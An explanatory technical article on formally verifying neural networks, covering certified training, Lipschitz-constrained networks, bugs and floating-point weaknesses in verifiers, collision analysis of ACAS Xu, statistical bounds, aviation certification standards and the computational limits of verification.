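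According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent leading methods build on interval bound propagation (IBP), a form of interval arithmetic that suits graphics processors. A layer turns a box with centre c and half-widths r into one with centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|·r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) explains that the aim is a guaranteed lower limit on how far the correct class's score exceeds each of the others. The training loss is the usual classification loss, computed from these limits.

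The two forms of the ramp network show the effect of certified training. Let the training point be x = 1 with a desired output of 1, and let the box run from 0 to 2. Both forms output 1 at the training point, so ordinary training gives them the same error of zero. But interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2] for the original form and [0, 1] for 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)). These enclosures allow a squared error of up to 4 for the original form but only 1 for the rewritten one, so certified training favors the rewritten form. More generally, it discourages large weights that cancel each other, like the 20, −40 and 20 in the bump network. Boxes then stay narrow as they pass through the layers, fewer neurons are undecided, and branch and bound has fewer cases to split.

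The loss also penalizes a network for the looseness of interval arithmetic, which reduces its accuracy. Small-box training, or SABR, is a compromise that uses an attack to find a bad input in the full box, then propagates only a small box around it. The result is no longer an upper bound on the loss over the full box, so a stronger verifier has to check the finished network.

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists these results for CIFAR-10, where every pixel value may change by up to the stated amount:

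| Training | Allowed change | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.5% | 65.8% | 62.6% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.7% | 35.3% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.9% | 35.4% | 35.3% |

The true worst-case accuracy lies between the last two columns, which differ by at most 3.2 percentage points, so the verifiers settled nearly every image. Most of the remaining errors are mistakes by the networks, which a better verifier could not remove.

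### The price in accuracy

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents a network with a fixed Lipschitz constant and reports better results than earlier networks of this kind on nearly every measure. The network keeps its matrices orthogonal by multiplying them at each training step by another matrix that is almost exactly orthogonal. It also replaces convolutions with one-pixel shifts. The paper bases this choice on a theorem that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible change of sign.

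Distances here are straight-line distances over all pixel values, with each value scaled from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10, one pixel value can change by up to 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values can change by about 0.65 of a step each.

| Images | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
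| CIFAR-10, with generated images | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100, with generated images | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported |

Ordinary networks passed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 80% on ImageNet years ago. Smooth networks are therefore a few points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and more than 20 points less accurate on ImageNet, and their guarantee covers only barely visible changes. Accuracy falls further when the guarantee covers a larger radius. Hu and colleagues trained a network with 2 billion parameters on ImageNet for a radius of 1, about seven times the earlier radius. Its ordinary accuracy was 41.0%, and its certified accuracy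 at that radius was 22.4%.

In 2021, a network with 21 million parameters reached 74.6% ordinary and 61.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255. BRONet, the 2025 network with block reflector layers, reached 81.6% and 70.6% with 68 million parameters. At a similar size, LipNeXt gets 81.5% and 71.2%, so its larger lead in the table comes from its size. Without more data, a larger network doesn't do better at every radius. Increasing the parameters from 64 to 256 million lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding generated images to the larger network's training set raised that accuracy by 11.6 points. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

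Hu and colleagues claim that LipNeXt gains 3 points on ImageNet at 36/255. The gain holds when LipNeXt is compared with BRONet trained on the same data. When BRONet is trained with generated images, it reaches 40.7%, only half a point below LipNeXt, and it has 86 million parameters while LipNeXt has 2 billion.

The two families of guarantees also suit different kinds of change. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 2/255, the image moves a straight-line distance of about 111/255. BRONet's certified accuracy is 42.5% at 108/255, so its safe radius covers the whole 2/255 box for fewer than 42.5% of images, while SABR's certified accuracy for that box is 62.6%. Yet BRONet is more accurate than SABR when attacked within the same box, at 68.8%, so it may be stable on many more images than can be proved from its single constant.

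### What a 1-Lipschitz network can fit

Results like these suggest that limiting the slope makes a network less capable, but researchers disagree about this. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues treat the idea as a misconception in *Pay attention to your loss* (2021). Dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network that assigns the same labels and so has the same accuracy.

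It is also easy to write down a 1-Lipschitz function that labels any separated training set correctly. Suppose every image of class A is at least 2m away from every image of class B. Let

F(x) = ½·(distance from x to the nearest B − distance from x to the nearest A).

Moving x by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so F is 1-Lipschitz. F is at least m on every A and at most −m on every B, so its sign gives the correct label.

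Training doesn't necessarily find such a function, because common losses depend on the size of the scores. With two classes and a margin of 0.1, the cross-entropy loss for a correct label is 0.64, nearly as high as for a coin toss. Multiplying the scores by 100 before computing the loss reduces the loss to 0.00005 without changing any predicted label. This factor therefore affects whether training concentrates on difficult images or on widening margins that are already adequate.

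The 2025 paper on BRONet concludes that Lipschitz networks cannot learn large margins because their capacity is limited. This is compatible with Béthune and colleagues' argument, which concerns labels and guarantees no margin wider than the gap between the classes. Their argument also does not show that the network will do well on new images. F labels each input by its nearest training image, which works poorly when photographs are compared pixel by pixel.

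Rescaling does not help in regression, because the output value itself has to be right. If two inputs are a distance r apart and their true outputs differ by D, a network with Lipschitz constant K must be wrong by at least (D − K·r)/2 at one of them. The target sin(2πx) falls from 1 to −1 between x = 0.25 and x = 0.75, so every 1-Lipschitz network has an error of at least 0.75 somewhere. For the square wave, the error near a jump is at least 0.5 for any K.

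If the target is continuous and its K_target is finite and known, setting K at or above K_target removes this obstacle. Novello and colleagues suggest leaving the last layer unconstrained so that training can choose K. The restriction may still make regression harder. In their heat-diffusion experiment, the Lipschitz network's mean squared error was about 1.5 times that of an ordinary network.

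## What a proof guarantees and where it can fail

A proof of stability shows that no exception exists for the given network, region and values of ε and δ. Proofs about output ranges and errors have the same form.

A proof holds only for the weights the verifier analysed. If engineers train the network further, or store its weights with fewer digits to fit a smaller chip, they have a new function and need a new proof. Even if the proof is valid, the system as a whole can still be unsafe.

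### Stable outputs can be wrong

A network that ignores its input is perfectly stable. A surrogate that predicted the same 81 stresses for every set of loads would pass the Airbus stability test at all 1,000 test points, whereas the real prototypes passed at about 55%.

If engineers know how fast the target can change, they can prove an error bound as well. Otherwise, they can specify properties that any correct network must have and check whether the network has them. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes using the Marabou verifier to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network in this way. When both aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turns its own aircraft away from the intruder. But the check showed that the network does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A stability proof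 could easily miss this, because a network that fails to turn for a whole range of similar inputs is stable there.

### Inputs outside the region

Suppose the target is y(x) = x and an engineer has proved that the ramp network's error is 0 between x = 0 and x = 1. At x = 3 the network still outputs 1, so its error is 2. The proof remains valid because it covers only inputs between 0 and 1.

The remedy is to check, while the system is running, that each input lies inside the region the proof covers. If that region is a box, the check takes two comparisons per input variable. The system also needs a fallback for inputs that fail, such as looking up the answer in a table.

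A monitor can also check the network's output. Cofer describes a demonstration by Collins Aerospace in which a neural network and a conventional backup program each plan a route around another aircraft. The monitor predicts where both aircraft will go and chooses between the plans. The demonstration included a deliberately defective network. This arrangement doesn't require a proof about the network, but engineers have to show that the monitor and the backup are reliable.

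### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is a program, so it may contain mistakes. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the program that Leino and colleagues wrote to certify labels from a network's margins and Lipschitz constants, and found several ways to make it approve labels that were not stable.

In one attack, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary network on handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer. These changes cancel, so the network's outputs and its true Lipschitz constant stay the same. But once the weights became small, a bug made the program compute far too small a constant. It certified that the network labeled 98.42% of the 10,000 test images correctly and would give the same label to any input within a distance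 of 1.58 of them. Tobler and colleagues found a counterexample within that distance for 8,682 of these images.

A second bug made the program approve any output whose scores were all equal, although a tie is the least stable result possible. An attacker could search for an input that scores 0 for every class and get it approved for any distance.

The design also had a flaw, because the program estimated each matrix norm by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix and its transpose. This method approaches the norm from below, so its estimate, like the largest sampled slope, can be too low. Tobler and colleagues instead used Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm of the matrix M, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller than the norm ‖M‖. Each step replaces the current matrix with its transpose times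 itself, which squares the norm. After n steps, the 2ⁿ-th root of the new matrix's Frobenius norm is therefore still an upper limit on ‖M‖, and this limit gets tighter with each step. For the 2 × 2 identity matrix, whose norm is 1, the limits are 1.41, 1.19, 1.09 and 1.04 after zero to three steps.

The program is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker that tests whether code meets its specification. The specification requires that if the program certifies an input's label, the network gives the same label to every input within the given distance. The program calculates with exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect its own results. The proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices.

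On a digit network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, the verified program certified 95.74% of the test images within a distance of 0.3. The unverified program certified 95.76%, so the stronger assurance came with almost no loss of accuracy. But the verified program took hours to compute the Lipschitz limits for a network on small colour photographs, although it then certified each label in about 8 milliseconds.

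Tobler and colleagues estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it, so verifying a large branch-and-bound verifier would be a lot of work. An alternative is a proof-producing verifier, which outputs evidence for a much simpler program to check. Anyone can already check a counterexample by running the network on it.

For the earlier proof that the bump network's output stays below 3, the evidence could be the split on ReLU(x − 0.5) and the two upper limits, 5x and 4 − 3x. The checker only has to confirm that these limits follow from the weights and that neither exceeds 2.5 in its own half, without searching for a good split or good slopes. A bug in the verifier may then prevent it from finding a proof, but a correct checker will reject any false proof it produces.

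One can also verify the mathematical rules that a method such as DeepPoly applies. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* explains that this verification has to cover all possible networks, because a certifier may carry out different steps on different architectures, and proving it sound for one does not prove it sound for the others.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Even a bug-free verifier usually proves a statement about real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation when they run a network. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so between 2²³ (8,388,608) and 2²⁴ it can only represent whole numbers.

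Suppose one layer adds 8,388,608 to the ramp network's output and the next layer subtracts it again. In real arithmetic, the output is unchanged and the Lipschitz constant is still 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the computer rounds the first sum to a whole number, so the final output is 0 for x from 0 to 0.5 and 1 for larger x up to 1. The network still fits both training points, but its output jumps from 0 to 1 between them.

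Networks with ordinary weights have much smaller rounding errors, but an attacker can still exploit them. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked networks that a complete verifier, MIPVerify, had declared stable around certain images:

1. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just prove its label stable.
2. They used the verifier to find the input in the surrounding box where the correct class had the smallest lead.
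3. They made random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to that input's pixels, looking for one where rounding errors changed the label.

The attack was tested on 32 handwritten digits and 32 small colour photographs, each with five ways of computing the convolutional layers. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, and 32 of those successes came from a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors.

The attack needs an image at the very edge of what the verifier can prove. CROWN was protected by its looser bounds. It proved stability for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard could still make CROWN produce a false proof when they chose the network's weights themselves. They also warn against relying on a small safety margin, such as verifying a radius of 0.1 but claiming only 0.09999. As the ramp example shows, weights can enlarge a rounding error far beyond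 such a margin.

The order of additions can also change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 when calculated from left to right, because the computer rounds 2²⁴ + 1 down to 2²⁴. But 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1. The order can depend on the processor, the software and the number of images processed at once. Szász and colleagues added neurons to networks to detect such differences and trigger wrong labels. With the same software on the same kind of processor, one of their networks was 98.11% accurate when it processed images in batches of ten and 0.11% accurate when it processed them one at a time.

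In one test of eight verifiers, including DeepPoly and β-CROWN, every verifier missed at least two of four kinds of backdoor. The verifiers that ran in 64-bit arithmetic were right in these cases about the network computed with exact real numbers, but the deployed network is a different function, so more precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve the problem. The backdoor that was hardest to detect never activated in any of the eight environments tested, so for now it shows a weakness in the verifiers rather than a working attack.

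### How much rounding matters in ordinary networks

Backdoors and specially darkened images are poor guides to the risk for a network that nobody has tampered with. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for false results from the certifier verified in Dafny. He found them for all three networks that the certifier's creators had used, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual distances, such as 0.3 for digits, he searched for counterexamples among ordinary 8-bit images and found none.

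He then used a trick like the one in the ramp example. He added a large constant to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled its effect in the output layer. The certifier's Lipschitz constants do not depend on added constants, so its results hardly changed. Each network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but some certified test images now had a counterexample within the usual distance:

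| Images | Added constant | Distance | Certified images with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 million | 0.3 | 24 (0.25%) |
| Items of clothing | 3 million | 0.25 | 204 (2.5%) |
| Small colour photographs | 4 million | 0.141 | 370 (7.9%) |

These counts come from an incomplete search, so the true numbers may be higher. Rounding is therefore a serious concern for anyone who downloads a network from an untrusted source, even if it rarely matters for networks they trained themselves.

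To fix this, Murray requires a larger margin. The margin must normally exceed L·ε, where L limits how fast it can change, but Murray adds an allowance for rounding that is valid at every input within ε. His method rejects all the false certificates he had found and, except on the colour photographs, few valid ones. He proved the theory in Rocq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, but the certifier he ran is an unverified Python program. The Dafny program's code is verified, but its theorem ignores rounding in the network.

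*Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari et al., 2025) shows how the allowance for rounding error depends on the number format. If u is the largest relative error in a single operation, rounding in a sum of n products has the same effect as changing each product by at most nu/(1 − nu) of its size. For a neuron with 784 inputs, this bound is about 0.005% in 32-bit arithmetic and 62% in 16-bit arithmetic.

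If each rounding error averages zero whatever the earlier errors were, the limit grows roughly with √n instead of n. In 16-bit arithmetic, the limit then falls to about 6% and holds with a probability of at least 99.9%. But an attacker who chooses the weights can make all the errors have the same sign, so this smaller limit doesn't protect against an attack.

Engineers can also avoid the problem by changing how the network runs. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and neuron values to multiples of fixed steps that are large enough for the computer to remove any error by rounding to the nearest multiple. Szász and colleagues point out that interval arithmetic is sound for the deployed network if the network always adds numbers in one known order and the verifier uses the same order and rounding rules. Fixing the order rules out some shortcuts that make networks fast.

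### Safe advice that ends in a collision

When a network controls a system, its outputs affect its later inputs, so a proof about single outputs does not cover what happens when the network acts repeatedly. For example, a verifier may prove that an ACAS Xu network always orders a turn when an intruder approaches from straight ahead, but not that the turn comes early enough to avoid a collision.

Bak and Tran, in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the movement of the aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. They counted a collision if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

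The method works backwards from collisions. It divides all possible collision states into 1,267,200 small sets by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. For each set, it calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and keeps only the states in which the network, with its inputs rounded to a grid, would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. It then repeats this step, going back one second at a time. If no states are left, the collisions in that set cannot happen. If it reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

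It found such paths within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, a slow drone received its first turn advisory too late to escape a fast intruder. In another, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into that path.

In a third case, which took 159 seconds, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180° to 180°. The ACAS Xu stability proofs described earlier would miss a problem here because they never compare these two ends of the range. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input a strong candidate for the cause of the collision.

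They also proved safety for drones that fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which required 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. The proof applies to the system with rounded inputs and checks for collisions only once per second. The proof failed for speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and they found a real collision at 964.

Random simulation would have missed many of these problems. In 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so most runs of 1.5 million encounters would have included no collisions.

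### Proofs and statistical guarantees

A probably approximately correct (PAC) bound is a statistical guarantee. It limits how often a network makes mistakes, on average, over the inputs it will meet in use. Suppose the network is already finished and engineers test it on m inputs drawn independently from the same source as those future inputs. With a probability of at least 1 − q,

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/q) / (2m)).

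With 1,000 tests, 10 errors and q = 0.05, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most 1% + 3.9% = 4.9%. The remaining 5% is the chance that the tests were unrepresentative.

If the bump network's spike is narrowed to a width of 0.0002, with a target of y(x) = x and inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the output is wrong for only 0.02% of inputs. A thousand tests will probably find no error, and the PAC bound of 3.9% is true, but an attempt to prove that the output never exceeds 1 would fail. The PAC bound may be enough if mistakes do little harm and inputs really are random. It gives no protection against an attacker who looks for the spike, or against conditions that keep bringing the input back to it.

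Walker and Lomuscio, in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, combine the two kinds of guarantee. If a proof shows that a network makes no mistakes in a region containing a share p of real inputs, all its mistakes lie outside. A simple way to use this is to draw all the tests from outside the region and multiply the resulting bound by 1 − p. Suppose the region contains half of all real inputs. An error rate of 1% over all inputs then means about 2% outside the region, because all the errors lie there. With 1,000 tests from outside the region, the bound is (2% + 3.9%) × 0.5, or about 2.9% instead of 4.9%. Without a proof, halving the statistical term of 3.9% would take four times as many tests. (The paper gives an increase of 4,300%, but its formula gives 300%.)

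Walker and Lomuscio draw tests from all inputs. They calculate that with 100 tests and a measured error rate of 5%, verifying a region that contains 21% of the inputs cuts the chance that the bound fails from 5% to 2.5%. Their derivation assumes that tests inside the region add nothing to the gap between the true and measured error rates. But these tests always succeed, which can push the measured rate below the true one, so their figures are less reliable than the simple calculation.

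Either version needs a region where the network is correct, not just stable. The region must not depend on the tests, so verified balls around the test images do not qualify. Nobody knows p exactly, so it has to be estimated from another random sample, which adds another chance of error.

When there are no true outputs to test against, Amir and colleagues (2023) use agreement between separately trained networks instead. A verifier can find the largest disagreement between two networks by giving them the same input and bounding the difference between their outputs. For the ramp and bump networks, it would find the difference of 2 at x = 0.5. If several other networks agree with the ramp network, the bump network becomes suspect. However, networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If the target had a spike at 0.5, the smooth networks would all miss it, and the method would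 flag the only correct network as suspect.

### Aviation rules

Regulators have begun to consider how such proofs fit into the approval of aircraft. In April 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace published a report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). Its example is a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for use in maintenance on the ground. According to Cofer, the project examined stability, robustness and monotonicity (the output moves in only one direction as an input increases). The project used statistical methods to check the quality of the data.

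According to EASA, the project showed that formal methods can help meet some of the main certification objectives in its guidance on machine learning, including those for stability and robustness. The report does not recommend a particular tool, and it names scalability as the main challenge.

A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, AS6983, later renumbered ARP6983 and known in Europe as ED-324. In the outline that Cofer presented in May 2023, engineers have to show that a trained network has no unintended behavior in three respects:

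- Generalization concerns inputs within the intended operating range but between training points.
- Stability concerns small changes around training points.
- Robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the operating range, which is a different meaning from MathWorks' stability plus correctness.

Of these three requirements, only generalization would expose the bump network's spike. The outline also requires engineers to show that the final program on the aircraft's hardware preserves the trained network's properties, and they would have to account for rounding at this step.

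A second project, MLEAP, spent two years studying guarantees of generalization and robustness. EASA published the project's final report in 2024 and said the findings would support its rulemaking on AI and its part in the EUROCAE working group.

Cofer thinks even the most critical aircraft functions could use neural networks if the networks have only a few numerical inputs with fixed limits. Engineers could then justify the claim that a network has no unintended behavior with formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. He expects networks that process camera images to remain a problem, because they are very large and it is hard to specify exactly what they should do.

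## Why proofs stop at small networks

Cofer's doubts about large networks have several unrelated causes. Some are theorems that apply to every possible method of proof, while others are weaknesses in today's bounds that better methods may reduce.

### Logic puzzles inside networks

In the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a program can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

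The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula has variables that can be true or false, and clauses such as "a or not b or c". The question is whether some assignment satisfies every clause. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of test networks built from such formulas. A formula with v variables and c clauses needs a single hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, which one can construct like this:

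- Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
- Each clause gets a neuron that outputs 1 if the clause is broken and 0 if it is satisfied. For "a or not b or c" this is ReLU(b − a − c), which equals 1 only when b = 1 and a = c = 0.
- The first output is 1 minus the sum of the clause neurons, so it reaches 1 only when no clause is broken.
- The second output adds up ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) over all the inputs. Each of these terms is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between.

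Suppose a verifier tries to prove that no input makes the first output at least 1 while the second is at most 0. The counterexamples are exactly the solutions of the puzzle. The second output is necessary because, without it, setting every input to 0.5 would satisfy all the clause neurons of any formula. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired flaws in the 2017 proof and confirmed that one hidden layer is enough.

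One run of the network is enough to check a counterexample to a property. But if a standard assumption of complexity theory is right, no proof format gives a short proof for every true property, so a verifier that produces proofs may have to output a very long one. In the 2026 competition, the test networks came from 50 formulas with a solution, for which the property was false, and 50 without, for which it was true. The tools NNV and n2v found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the true properties.

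Lipschitz constants are no easier to compute. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Jordan and Dimakis proved, again under a standard assumption, that no fast algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor of √d for every ReLU network with d inputs. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, √d is 28.

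### What worst-case hardness leaves open

These theorems rule out a method that is fast on every network, but a particular network may still be easy to verify. The largest 3-SAT formulas in the competition have 100 variables and about 10³⁰ possible assignments, yet four of the thirteen tools settled all 100 formulas within a limit of about 100 seconds each.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) also notes that verifiers have improved rapidly, although verification is NP-hard in general. The paper is about finding the smallest set of input features that determines a network's prediction however the other features vary. The difficulty of this search depends heavily on the network's structure. For general networks, it can take exponentially many verification queries, each of which is NP-hard.

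For a neural additive model, which adds up separate functions of one feature each, the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of features. The output is also easy to bound, since the largest possible sum over a box is the sum of the largest values of its parts. However, the features cannot interact, which can make the model less accurate. Refaeli and colleagues prove that if each part may depend on several features, even a fixed number of them, finding the smallest set is as hard as for general networks.

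### Each input multiplies the work

The number of inputs affects how many on-off patterns can occur. A hidden layer of 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable patterns. With five inputs, at most about 2 × 10¹⁰ of these can occur, because the 300 flat boundaries where the ReLUs switch on or off cannot cut a five-dimensional space into more pieces than that. With 300 or more inputs, all 2³⁰⁰ patterns can occur.

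For n neurons in one layer and a fixed number of inputs d, the number of possible patterns grows like nᵈ. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, if another standard assumption holds, no method can be fundamentally faster on every network than listing these patterns, so d has to stay in the exponent of the running time.

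Tilings grow in the same way, since k divisions of each of d inputs give kᵈ boxes. MathWorks checked 12⁵ boxes for its ACAS Xu network in 16.1 seconds. At that speed, and assuming that a box takes no longer when it has more dimensions, the times would be:

| Inputs | Divisions per input | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 248,832 | 16 seconds |
| 8 | 12 | 430 million | 8 hours |
| 10 | 12 | 62 billion | 46 days |
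| 12 | 12 | 8.9 trillion | 18 years |
| 784 | 2 | 10²³⁶ | 2 × 10²²⁴ years |

The last row describes a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels. Dividing each pixel's range in two only separates dark from light, so each box would still contain a vast range of pictures, and its bounds would probably be useless.

Verifying small boxes around known images avoids this count but covers almost none of the space. If each pixel may rise or fall by 1/255 of the brightness range, one box fills about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶⁵¹ of the space of 28 × 28 images. This figure exaggerates the problem, because most of that space is noise that no camera would record. But covering only the realistic images would require a precise definition of them first.

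Even a network with millions of weights can be verified if it has very few inputs. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled all 32 questions about networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters (weights and biases), although most of the weights are zero. The questions covered every input in a square, not just small boxes. α,β-CROWN also settled all 12 questions about the entire allowed state space of control systems with two to six variables.

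### Errors that grow with depth

Even for one small box, the bounds may be too loose to prove a true property, and they tend to get looser with every layer. Suppose a layer turns x and y into (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, with added constants that keep both ReLU inputs positive. A second such layer removes the constants and restores the original x and y. After 20 of these layers, the values range over the same square as at the start. But interval arithmetic treats the two values as independent and widens each interval by a factor of √2 per layer, so after 20 layers the intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

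DeepPoly and CROWN give exact bounds in this example because back-substitution cancels the extra terms and no neuron is undecided. Undecided neurons cause errors that compound, because wide bounds in one layer loosen the lines in the next. If each layer widened the bounds by an extra 20%, they would be about 38 times too wide after 20 layers. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same compounding and says it often leaves the final bounds inconclusive.

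Better lines around each ReLU help only a little. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, studied methods that enclose each neuron's graph separately in a convex region, as DeepPoly and CROWN do. For an undecided ReLU, the tightest such region is the triangle between the upper line and the graph. The researchers computed the best bounds that these triangles allow, which took more than 22 years of processor time. On networks for handwritten digits and small photographs, these bounds hardly narrowed the gap between what faster methods could prove and what attacks could break.

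This barrier also explains why linear bounds alone could not get the bump network's upper limit below 10.5. It does not apply to methods that consider several neurons together or split them into cases. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two best tools of 2022 added multi-neuron constraints to branch and bound, and needed graphics processors to handle the extra work. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) recommends certification mainly for uses where safety or security is critical, because it takes so much computation.

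The difficulty also depends on how a network is written. ReluSplitter, a program that supplied one of the 2026 benchmarks, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more undecided neurons. For example, a neuron that always receives a value z between 1 and 3 simply outputs z. One can replace it with

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

which also equals z, but both new neurons are undecided. With lower lines of slope 0.5, linear bounds can only place the result between z − 0.5 and z + 0.5. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN settled all 120 questions. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that combines an attack with CROWN and α-CROWN but never splits neurons, settled 43%.

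### How far verifiers reach

The yearly competition gives the best measurements of what verifiers can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. In 2026, that track had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of its 3,373 questions, or 94%.

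That percentage makes verification look easier than it is. Nearly a third of the questions concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and SuperSimple alone settled 46% of all the questions. The results vary greatly between benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Region | Time limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Boxes around reworded sentences | 20 s | 100% of 1,080 |
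| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges set by ten safety properties | 116 s | 100% of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to an image | 100 s | 80% of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Small changes to an image | 100 s | 88.5% of 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to between one pixel and all pixels | 20 min on average | 100% of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Every value within 1/255 | 100 s | 61.5% of 200 |

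The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks leave out images that plain CROWN or a similar method can verify, so the verified percentages would be higher on typical test images. However, the CIFAR-100 networks were trained with CROWN's bounds, which makes them easier to verify than ordinary networks.

VGG-16 is much larger than the others, but there were only 18 questions about it. Some of these allow only one pixel to change, which leaves far fewer dimensions to search than the image has. VGG-16 entered the competition in 2022 and is still the largest network for which the 2026 report lists a size. This is only weak evidence that growth in network size has stalled, because Brix and colleagues warn that changing benchmarks make it hard to track progress from year to year.

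The vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers. They classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly and use a simpler form of normalization than standard transformers. One tool, ACT, reported all 200 properties as proved, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. This result needs independent confirmation because the benchmark contains almost no properties with known counterexamples, so it would rarely expose a false proof. The organizers also penalized ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect.

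In October 2026, Mistral reported that its language model Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters. That is about 7,600 times as many as VGG-16 and 14 million times as many as the largest of these vision transformers. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to difficulty, but improving solve rates by a few percent will not close gaps this large.

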